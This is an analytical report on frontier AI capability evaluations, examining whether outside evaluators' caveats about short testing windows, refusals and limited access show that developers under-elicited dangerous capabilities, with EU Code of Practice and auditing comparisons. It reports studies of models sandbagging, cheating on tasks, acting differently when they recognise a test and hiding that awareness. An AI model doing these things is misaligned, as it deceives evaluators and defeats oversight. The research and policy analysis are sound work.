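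Scoring a model by its best attempt makes sense for hacking, because a hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked. It may be less fair for expert biology questions, because the person asking may have no way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

A short testing window does not usually force an evaluator to set a low token limit. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues drew on would cost about $3,550 per model at that average. The attempts can run in parallel if the developer allows enough traffic. Charnock and colleagues point out that traffic limits may prevent evaluators who have only the public version of a model from getting statistically significant results. If the developer allowed enough traffic and the evaluator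 still set a low token limit, the resulting under-elicitation was probably avoidable.

### Refusals counted as inability

Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers a share c of the rest correctly. If refusals count as zero, its score is (1 − r) × c. If the evaluator leaves them out, its score is c. Without refusals, its accuracy could be anywhere from (1 − r) × c, if it got every refused question wrong, to (1 − r) × c + r, if it got them all right.

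A model that refuses 35% of a test and gets 65% of the rest right scores 42% if refusals count as zero. Its accuracy without refusals could be anything from 42% to 77%. At a refusal rate of 90%, the score is almost no evidence of what the model knows.

SecureBio encountered both situations when it compared GPT-5.5 with other models. On a test of practical work with especially dangerous human pathogens, the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. If SecureBio had counted refusals as zero, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%, whatever its capability.

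Correcting for refusals can also change how models rank. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each refused roughly 16% of the questions on a test of rare, expert-level biology. SecureBio left those questions out, and the models scored 57.2% and 56.2%. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused 4.9% and scored 53.2%. Counting refusals as zero would lower the two older models' scores to about 48% and 47%, below GPT-5.5's.

The corrected scores may be too high, because a model does not refuse at random and the questions it answers may be easier than the ones it refuses. Opus 4's high score on less than a tenth of the pathogen test is therefore poor evidence that it knew more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio marked results with many refusals on its charts so that readers would not take them at face value.

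More testing time does little to help when a model refuses the tasks. SecureBio ran the GPT-5.5 checkpoint at least 20 times on its protein-design tasks, compared with 10 times for other models, and still had too few attempts without refusals to draw firm conclusions. The evaluator needs a version of the model with its safeguards turned off, like the one SecureBio later received for GPT-5.6 Sol.

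### Hidden reasoning and deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose. An evaluator who sees only the final answers may be unable to tell a deliberate mistake from an honest one, but the model's written reasoning sometimes shows why it made the mistake.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also exposed many cases of cheating. METR later examined 81 records with visible reasoning from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its automated monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, and its staff judged all seven to be false alarms.

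This was useful but fairly weak reassurance. METR called the sample very limited. In an earlier test, the monitor had missed 21% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR also thought the model could probably have recognised METR's tasks as tests.

Other experiments show that a model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes one that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning to remove its remarks about being tested, and the rate of covert actions (such as secretly breaking a rule) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can't edit the reasoning.

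Written reasoning may also be incomplete. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, it found signs of test awareness in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned this awareness in only 0.8%.

These figures describe how a model behaves, and nobody can convert them into an amount of missed capability. Apollo Research also published them while arguing that evaluators like itself should get more access. They do support the narrower point that an evaluator without access to a model's reasoning or internals has fewer ways to rule out deliberate underperformance.

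### No further training and no access to internals

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much more an evaluator can recover by changing a model than by prompting it. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They saved versions at several stages and added one from earlier work, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds that altered the model's internal states or its weights (the numbers set during training).

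The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The suppression method that scored best at removing the knowledge while preserving the model's other abilities cut this to 26%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, while the best attack on the model itself raised it to 66%. An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

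Across the eight methods, changing the model recovered between 7 and 40 percentage points more than the best prompts did. The most effective attacks gave the model a small amount of further training, which did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI also contributed private prompt-based attacks that most of the researchers had not seen, and training matched or beat those on 60 of the 65.

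The training might have taught the models the answers instead of recovering what they already knew. That seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the models received so little training and their scores rose only to about the original level.

The original model, whose knowledge nobody had suppressed, scored 75% with the best prompts and 71% with the best change to the model, so access to the weights added nothing. The large gaps found by Che and colleagues therefore apply to models in which something is holding a capability back, such as refusal training or an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. Developers do both, but the experiment used one small model and a question-and-answer test, so its percentages should not be used to estimate a current model's ability to act as an agent.

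### Separating access from time

Researchers have often studied hidden capabilities with password-locked models, which perform badly on purpose unless the input contains a secret trigger. Researchers can use the trigger to check that the ability is still there. These models are an imperfect substitute for a real case. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that prompting and further training have easily recovered what such models hide, so a method's success on them may be better evidence that the lock is weak than that the method is strong.

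One experiment with these models helps separate the effect of access from that of time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models and another tried to work out which were underperforming. Two were underperforming and three were honest, though two of the honest ones had distracting habits such as switching languages. The score is the number of models the testers judged correctly, so it measures detection, not capability.

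The testers had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. Of the five models, they judged only Oak correctly. It underperformed on hacking tasks and improved by eight percentage points when they changed the prompts. They suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit for release, though it was underperforming on many tests.

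In the second phase the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example raised its scores sharply, and the testers now identified it as underperforming. They also cleared one of the honest models, Maple. But they ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking tasks, and they lowered the probability they gave to Oak underperforming on those tasks from 75% to 45%, although it was.

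Taylor and colleagues later found that the missing training runs would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, another honest model. The last row of the table adds these two judgements to the second-phase result.

| Stage | Access | Time | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | Prompts, transcripts and internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second phase | The same, plus training | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
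| Estimate made afterwards | Same as the second phase | Enough to finish the training runs | Up to 4 of 5 |

On these figures, access to training brought a net gain of one model, and more time might have brought two more. These effects can't be fully separated because the testers received extra hours along with the extra access. The last line is also optimistic because the researchers knew the answers by then. Still, the testers had already spent 160 hours without finding Cedar, and once they could train the models, lack of time became the obstacle. An evaluator who receives deep access for only a few days may be unable to use much of it.

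Training sometimes raised the scores of the honest models, so an improvement after training did not prove that a model had been holding back. The same ambiguity would arise if a developer retrained a released model and it then scored higher than it had in an external evaluation.

### Cases where more effort adds little or lowers the score

Scores on some tests, such as HealthBench, level off early. UK AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. *Evidence for inference scaling* also notes that the large gains in hacking may not extend to all software engineering. METR compared how several models' time horizons changed as they used more tokens and judged that higher token budgets were unlikely to help those models.

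Even within hacking, the benefit of more spending or tool use depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on offensive tasks rose steadily with spending, while on defensive tasks the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash made more than 100 tool calls and levelled off at a lower score.

Evaluators can also learn little from a larger budget when a model already does very well on a test. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so UK AISI would need longer tasks to learn more about them. By contrast, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that METR expected to take a person more than 20 hours. Five attempts can't rule out occasional success, but GPT-5 had failed in the same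 way, and there was no sign of a large hidden improvement.

Careful work can also lower a score. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more time and resources are less likely to overestimate a dangerous capability, because they can repeat tests and learn more about the context. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor checked 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, of which METR's staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, a fall of 28%.

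The estimate rose by almost exactly that proportion when METR removed the faulty tasks. With both corrections, the horizon was 3 hours 28 minutes. An evaluator without time to make either correction would have reported 3 hours 48 minutes, slightly overstating the model's ability. A caveat about limited time therefore does not by itself show that the published score was too low.

### The missing experiment

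None of these experiments varied only the length of the testing window. The studies of computing budgets varied how long the model worked on a task, but didn't compare different amounts of evaluator time. Che and colleagues varied the method of attack. Taylor and colleagues varied access and time together, and their result for time alone is an estimate made after the answers were known.

Published evaluations can't show how much a short test misses. METR spent about a week on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three weeks on GPT-5, but the models were different and METR's methods had changed in between. Nobody could say how much of any difference in the findings came from the extra two weeks.

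A direct test would give several equally skilled teams the same checkpoint, access and computing budget. The organisers would randomly assign each team a window of one, two or four weeks and compare the capabilities the teams measured. They would have to check successes for cheating, because a longer window might only give teams more chances to record false ones. They would also need both experienced teams and newcomers, because a team that arrives with a working scaffold may lose much less from a short window. Evaluators could run the experiment on a model that has already been released.

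## What does a caveat show about the developer's own testing?

An evaluator's caveat is a statement about the evaluator's own test. Readers often take it as a criticism of the developer's testing as well, which is a much larger conclusion. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety evaluations as her graduate-school journal club read scientific papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Asking this about a caveat separates four claims:

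1. The outside test was limited.
2. The outside result understates the model's capability.
3. The developer's own assessment understated the capability too.
4. The developer knew that its assessment was too low.

### The outside test and its result

An evaluator's statement that its test was limited is good evidence, because the evaluator knows when access began and which experiments it dropped. Details make the statement easier to check. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes six kinds of context for evaluators to report: the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and the mechanisms for review. SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra has some of this detail. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and it ended up with only four days. If those figures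 were wrong, OpenAI could dispute them more easily than a general statement about "limited time".

Showing that the result is too low also requires some sign that more effort would have raised it. METR gave one for o3 in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's explanation that it had tested the model in "a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher benchmark performance with more elicitation effort. Unlike many caveats, METR's included both the direction of the likely error and a reason for it. This was still a forecast, though one by experienced testers. Rerunning the same checkpoint with a better scaffold would test it, provided that someone checked the new successes for cheating.

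The size of the shortfall matters too. If the developer would add safeguards at a test score of 80%, a five-point shortfall could change the decision for a model that scored 78%, but not for one that scored 30%. Caveats rarely include an estimate of the shortfall's size, and experiments on other models can't supply one.

### The developer's own assessment

It is hardest to show that the developer also under-elicited the model, because the developer usually has more time and fuller access than the evaluator. SecureBio's four days with Astra did not limit how long OpenAI's own staff could test the model.

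Developers sometimes report higher scores than outside testers do, as OpenAI did for o3 on FrontierMath, an expert mathematics benchmark. TechCrunch quotes the outside testers' suggestion that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. If the scaffold or the computation explains the gap, the outside testers' score understated the model's ability and OpenAI's was more accurate.

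A caveat about limited time or access weakens the assurance that an outside test provides. If outsiders get a higher score than the developer from the same checkpoint, and the successes are genuine, they have found something the developer missed. A limited test is less likely to find it, so a caveat should make readers less confident that anyone would have caught a mistake by the developer. That is a reason to want better checks, but it is not evidence that the developer made a mistake.

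Evidence of a mistake has to come from the developer's own work, including the scaffolds and token budgets it used, how it handled refusals, whether it trained the model further, and whether scores had levelled off when it stopped testing. A higher score obtained after release can also help, if it comes from the same version of the model and from methods that were reasonably available at the time. A technique invented six months later may prove that the model had the capability all along, but not that the developer's testing was unreasonable.

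*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report in which eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations. This is more relevant to OpenAI's internal testing than METR's caveat from the same month, because it suggests that OpenAI's own testers may have had little more time than the outsiders.

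The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which require custom datasets and further training, only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. If the report is right, OpenAI tested its newer models without further training, which can recover far more of a suppressed capability than prompting does. But the sources were unnamed, and their account does not show that OpenAI underestimated any particular model.

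Outside reviewers can also examine a developer's methods directly. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it adversarially to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers then assessed its methods and results over several weeks and identified gaps, and OpenAI changed the training process in response. If such a reviewer wrote that the developer had stopped training while scores were still rising, the caveat would be direct evidence about the developer's elicitation.

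### What the developer knew

Proof that a developer had under-elicited a model would not show that the developer knew it had. An honest team can overlook a broken tool or overrate its own scaffold. To show that the developer knew, someone would need internal messages, logs of a higher score that it left out of its assessment, or a warning that reached it before release.

A caveat can show what the developer knew before release only if the evaluator sent it to the developer before then, for example in a draft. Even then, it would usually show only that the developer knew the outside test was limited. It would show more if the evaluator had also pointed out a fault in the developer's own tests.

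### Developers' replies

Developers' main reply is that outside tests add to their own. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that independent evaluations "supplement" those it conducts under its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. It argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods and specialist expertise.

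This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a weak outside test that the internal one was weak too. But a developer that gives this answer cannot also present the outside result as strong confirmation of its own. The answer also fails in some of the cases the Forum describes. Developers sometimes hire outsiders for expertise or staff they lack, which the Forum says may help with highly specialised or classified subjects. The outside work is then part of the developer's own assessment, so the evaluator's lack of time is a limitation of that assessment too.

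A developer may also reply that the evaluator tested an earlier checkpoint and that the released model is different. That is sometimes true, but further training can add a capability as well as remove a fault. In 2025, OpenAI instead maintained that intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final models, after a former technical employee had called testing them bad practice. A developer can't make both arguments about the same model. If the two versions are nearly identical, the evaluator's findings and reservations apply to the release, but if they differ a lot, the outside test provides little assurance about the model people will use.

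Some tests may be impractical for outsiders however long they have. OpenAI says the adversarial training of gpt-oss needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. This seems plausible, and is a reason for outsiders to review the developer's methods instead of repeating the work. But the public then depends more on what the developer discloses.

Longer testing windows can also delay a release. The Forum notes that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing resources. The Decoder reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A developer may reasonably decide that some extra testing isn't worth the delay, but how much a delay would hurt the developer has no bearing on whether the shorter test found everything. The developer can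 also avoid some of the delay by giving evaluators access earlier in development and letting them repeat a few important tests on the final version.

OpenAI denied that its faster testing was inadequate. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (TechBriefly, 2025). OpenAI also said that automation had made testing more efficient, that no standard required further training of the model, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

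Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. For example, a team that once spent a week grading answers by hand may now finish in an afternoon. But UK AISI has warned that automated tests alone may miss a model's most advanced capabilities. Whether OpenAI's balance was good therefore depends on how much work it still did by hand, and Heidecke's general assurance does not show how much that was.

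### When the inference is stronger

A caveat counts more against a developer that relied on the outside result. This is clearest when the developer has no comparable test of its own, because any weakness in the outside test is then a weakness in the developer's assessment. Anthropic relied less heavily on METR for Claude Opus 5.5, citing external findings as consistent with a conclusion it had also reached from its own evidence.

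Outsiders often can't tell how much a developer relied on a result. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outside findings. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports and judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding. Companies may have acted without announcing it. But if they do ignore most outside findings, few release decisions depend on them, and arguments that rest on the developer's reliance will seldom work.

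The inference is also stronger if the developer used the same weak method. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only on its Codex scaffold, where METR got much lower results, OpenAI's estimate would probably have been too low. METR's comparison does not show that OpenAI tested only there. Developers often use several methods. For example, OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability with automated public and private benchmarks and expert-driven assessments. A fault in an outsider's automated test might have affected only part of that work.

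A developer that ignores an evaluator's request for more time is in a worse position, especially if the evaluator explained what it might be missing. The developer then knew of a specific gap and released the model without letting the evaluator fill it. It could still answer that its own staff had already done the missing work. SecureBio's lost day with Astra is a weaker example, because NPR reports that SecureBio received less time than agreed but doesn't report that it asked for more and OpenAI refused.

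If scores were still rising when an outside evaluator's access ended, that is strong evidence that its result was too low. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at 100 million tokens per attempt. Whether such a finding counts against the developer depends on how far the developer's own tests went. If those tests stopped at a similar budget, the developer probably missed the same capability. If they continued until the scores levelled off, the developer can answer the caveat by publishing that result.

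### Routine and specific caveats: an invented calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. In 200 of 1,000 model releases, the developer under-elicited a dangerous capability, and in the other 800 its testing was adequate. Before reading any evaluator's report, a regulator would therefore put the chance of under-elicitation in any given release at 20%.

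A routine caveat is a general warning that more time might have revealed more. Suppose evaluators write one in 90% of under-elicited cases and 80% of adequately elicited ones. A specific caveat, in this example, is about a problem that probably also affected the developer's own tests, such as a faulty scaffold that the developer both supplied and used itself. Suppose evaluators write one in 50% of under-elicited cases and 10% of adequately elicited ones.

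| | Routine caveat | Specific caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Under-elicited releases with the caveat (of 200) | 180 | 100 |
| Adequate releases with the caveat (of 800) | 640 | 80 |
| All releases with the caveat | 820 | 180 |
| Chance of under-elicitation, given the caveat | 180/820, about 22% | 100/180, about 56% |

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds, it multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the caveat appears in under-elicited cases than in adequate ones:

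odds after the caveat = odds before × likelihood ratio

The starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The routine caveat has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the specific one has a ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

The routine caveat barely changes the probability that a developer was careless, because evaluators write it in most cases whether the developer was careful or not. Something like this is probably true in practice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. If most evaluators are short of time, the caveat does little to separate careful developers from careless ones.

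In the example, a report with no routine caveat is more informative than a report with one. Only 20 of the 180 releases without the caveat were under-elicited, so the chance of under-elicitation falls from 20% to about 11%. Before relying on a missing caveat, a regulator would have to make sure that no one had removed it from the evaluator's report.

A detailed caveat can still be weak evidence about the developer's own testing. Suppose an evaluator describes precisely how a bug in its own scaffold lowered the score, but the developer never used that scaffold. Evaluators might write such a caveat in 50% of cases where the developer under-elicited the capability and 40% of cases where its elicitation was adequate. The caveat would then raise the chance that the developer under-elicited the capability only to about 24%, even though it is excellent evidence that the evaluator's score was too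 low.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. The specific caveat raises a starting probability of 5% to about 21%, and one of 50% to about 83%. Two people who interpret a caveat the same way can therefore still reach different conclusions about the developer.

A regulator should also avoid counting one problem twice. If two evaluators complain about the same faulty scaffold, the second complaint adds little to the first. Multiplying the odds by five for each complaint would give 86%, but that would be right only if the complaints were independent evidence.

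### A comparison with financial auditing

Auditors have formal grades for cases in which they couldn't obtain enough evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets them out in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. An auditor gives a qualified opinion if undetected errors could be material, meaning large enough to matter, but not pervasive. This opinion approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the problem. If the possible errors could be both material and pervasive, for example because they might affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, which means giving no opinion.

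An auditor gives an adverse opinion after obtaining enough evidence and concluding that the accounts contain material and pervasive errors. An auditor who issues a disclaimer has not found that the accounts are wrong, and the standard refers to undetected misstatements "if any". Anyone who treats an evaluator's caveat as proof of under-elicitation makes the same mistake as someone who reads a disclaimer as an adverse opinion.

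ISA 705 also distinguishes limits on an audit by their source. A fire may have destroyed the company's records, the company may have appointed the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count, or management may have barred the auditor from the count. If management imposed the limit and it is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor must normally inform those who oversee the company and look for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where practicable, and otherwise issue a disclaimer. Under ISA 705, a limit imposed by management may also affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud.

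Four of the evaluators' caveats might receive these grades:

| Evaluator and model | Nearest grade | Reason | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 | Qualified opinion | It published results but expected better performance with more effort | Short window and simple scaffolds |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Qualified opinion | It reduced its scope | Short window, one day less than agreed |
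| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Disclaimer on the time horizon; qualified opinion on the risk | It had no robust measurement but used other evidence | Cheating by the model and loopholes in the tasks |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | Disclaimer | It gave no formal assessment | New experiments would have taken too long |

These grades are rough, and SecureBio's is the least certain because it depends on how much the dropped tests mattered. The source of the limit is also uncertain. An auditor would call it a limit imposed by management if OpenAI cut the fifth day, but a problem of timing if SecureBio lost the day to a technical fault.

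METR worked around a limit in judging GPT-5.6 Sol by using other evidence. Under the auditing standard ISA 705, being unable to carry out one procedure doesn't count as a limit on the audit if the auditor can get sufficient evidence another way. Some of METR's other evidence came from OpenAI, so a "qualified" opinion seems fairer than a clean one for METR's conclusion about risk.

Evaluators could adopt some of the auditors' wording rules without the whole system. An auditor must name the type of opinion in a heading and explain the reason for it in the report. Auditors also can't use the phrase "subject to" in a qualified opinion, because under the standard it is not clear or forceful enough. By contrast, a reader of an AI evaluation may have to work out whether "preliminary" means the main conclusion is sound with one exception or the evaluator has reached no conclusion.

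The comparison with auditing fails in other respects. Auditors can check accounts against accounting rules, but evaluators have no comparable standard for the most that a model can do. A strict evaluator might also have to qualify every negative result, because it only sets a lower bound on the model's capability. A qualified audit opinion stands out because most opinions are clean. If every AI evaluation carried the same qualification, it would be as uninformative as a routine caveat.

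The comparison also fails because an auditor gives an opinion on management's own accounts, while most external evaluators test the model and give no opinion on the developer's results. Even a disclaimer from Apollo would therefore concern Claude Opus 4.6, not Anthropic's tests of it. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is closer to an audit because METR was criticising Anthropic's own assessment. Readers did not have to infer a weakness in that assessment from a limit on METR's work.

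## What do laws and standards require on evaluators' time and access?

Suppose an evaluator reports that it had three days with a model. If the law requires developers to give outside evaluators enough time, that report is direct evidence of a possible breach. If the law only requires developers to test their models well, the report is indirect evidence, because the developer's own staff may have tested the model for months. Some laws require a developer to publish how it uses outside evaluators, and a caveat can help show that the published account is false.

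The EU's AI Act regulates developers' own testing, and a voluntary EU code adds detailed terms for outside testing. The main American state laws rely more on publication, although Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The drafting chairs of the Code of Practice said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

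Since 2 August 2025, such a provider has had to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. Article 55 does not specify who must run the tests, and recital 114 of the Act mentions both internal and independent external testing, so a developer could argue that it met the article using only its own staff. Under Article 55 alone, an evaluator's complaint about a short testing window is only indirect evidence.

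The Code of Practice is much more specific. Developers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that departs from the Code on one point probably hasn't necessarily broken Article 55 either, but it can no longer rely on the Code for that point and needs another argument that it complies.

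A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. Article 55 requires it to show the European Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025. If Meta gave an outside evaluator only a week, it would not break a promise under the Code. The Commission could still ask how Meta had made sure its testing was good enough, and the Code would be an obvious standard of comparison.

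### The Code's rules on elicitation

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The appendix's examples include further training, prompt engineering, and adjusting the computing budget, rate limits, scaffold and tools.

It also sets two minimum standards. First, the developer must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. A lone amateur may only be able to prompt the model repeatedly, while a criminal group that steals it can retrain it. Second, the developer must match the set-up in which it expects people to use the model. If it expects customers to run the model in a coding agent that condenses earlier work, testing without that feature would fall short.

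These rules cover the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before putting a model on the market. The signatory also runs lighter tests at set points during development, and these do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. A caveat about a quick test halfway through training is therefore weak evidence about whether the signatory complied.

The rules also do not require a perfect result. A developer can use the best available methods and still miss a capability, so the Code requires the developer to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties.

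Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it scores 60% on a hacking test, and the model scores 52%. An outside evaluator reports that scores were still rising when the evaluator's access ended. If similar models have gained 12 points from further elicitation, the eight-point margin is too small. The developer could test further, add the safeguards anyway or explain why this model would gain less. If the developer ignored the caveat, the caveat would be evidence about how it decided to release the model, even if it did not show that the developer's own tests were poor.

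The developer must also describe its elicitation methods in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when "fully elicited". It must also include at least five randomly chosen input and output samples from each relevant evaluation. An official could check these for broken tool calls or repeated refusals that artificially lower a score. Five samples might miss a rare fault, but the AI Office can ask for more.

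### Who gets the 20 business days?

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give "model evaluation teams" enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether these teams include external evaluators. The Code's rules on the Model Report link Appendix 3.4 to "internal model evaluation teams" and Appendix 3.5 to independent external evaluators. But Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources "pursuant to Appendix 3.4", and Appendix 3.4 mentions external evaluators in its provisions on staffing. The better reading is that the benchmark covers both groups, and applies to external evaluators through the cross-reference in Appendix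 3.5.

Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a minimum that signatories must provide for most evaluations. This is somewhat stronger than the text, which requires adequate time and gives 20 days as an example. What counts as adequate depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. A developer might be able to justify giving evaluators ten days to rerun a familiar benchmark with a working scaffold, but would find it much harder to justify three days to design a new kind of experiment.

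The 20 business days also include time for preparation and analysis. For example, an evaluator might receive technical information and an early version of the model, then spend eight business days adapting its tasks and repairing faults, ten testing the final checkpoint and two analysing the results. It would have had 20 business days for the work but might report a testing window of only ten. A reader comparing a published window with the Code therefore needs to know whether the evaluator could do useful preparation before the window opened.

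Besides time, Appendix 3.4 requires that teams receive enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that could lower the results. Where appropriate, they must also have access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. SecureBio's main difficulty with GPT-5.5 was refusals, so its caveat is more relevant to the rules about access than to the 20 days.

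### The duty to use outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model in addition to its own testing. The duty applies to each systemic risk, so an outside test of biology would not meet it for cyber offence. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

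The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or in management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This can matter when a developer cites a longer test by another organization. According to miclchen, Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks on GPT-5, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor. It is arguable whether that investment counts as dependence under the Code, since an investor doesn't necessarily depend on the company it invests in, but Microsoft's testing is certainly a weaker substitute for testing by an evaluator with no stake in the release.

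Signatories can skip the outside test in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed or that was on the market before the Code. For this to apply, the developer must expect no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

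This exemption could cover a cheaper or slightly adjusted version of an existing model. It would rarely cover a new flagship, which developers release because it can do more. Because the developer applies the test separately to each risk, a model that is much better at hacking but no better at biology could need an outside evaluation for cyber but not for biology.

The second exemption applies when a developer has searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is the time for applying and is separate from the 20 days for testing. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

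A developer should not be able to qualify for this exemption by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. If it first approached evaluators a week before release and they declined because a week was too short, it could hardly claim to have searched early. Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 raises a different problem, because Apollo received access but gave no formal assessment. If Anthropic had no other outside evaluator for the same risk, it would have trouble showing that a useful external evaluation had taken place. Apollo's decision would matter much less if another evaluator had covered that risk with adequate time.

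Measure 3.5 of the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too. An evaluator could use this access to finish work that it had to drop before release. If it then found a capability that made the original assessment materially inaccurate, the developer would have to update its Model Report within a reasonable time.

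### What the AI Office receives

In most cases, an evaluator's report reaches the AI Office, usually through the developer. Under Measure 7.4, a signatory must include any available reports from its external evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality duties allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A developer must also explain its choice of external evaluator or, if it used none, which exemption applied.

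Another provision may be more useful for checking a caveat. The developer must describe the access and resources it gave its internal teams and external evaluators, or arrange for the external evaluators to send their part directly to the AI Office. Officials can then compare what each group was given. If the developer's staff also had only five days, an outside evaluator's complaint about a five-day window is highly relevant to the internal test too.

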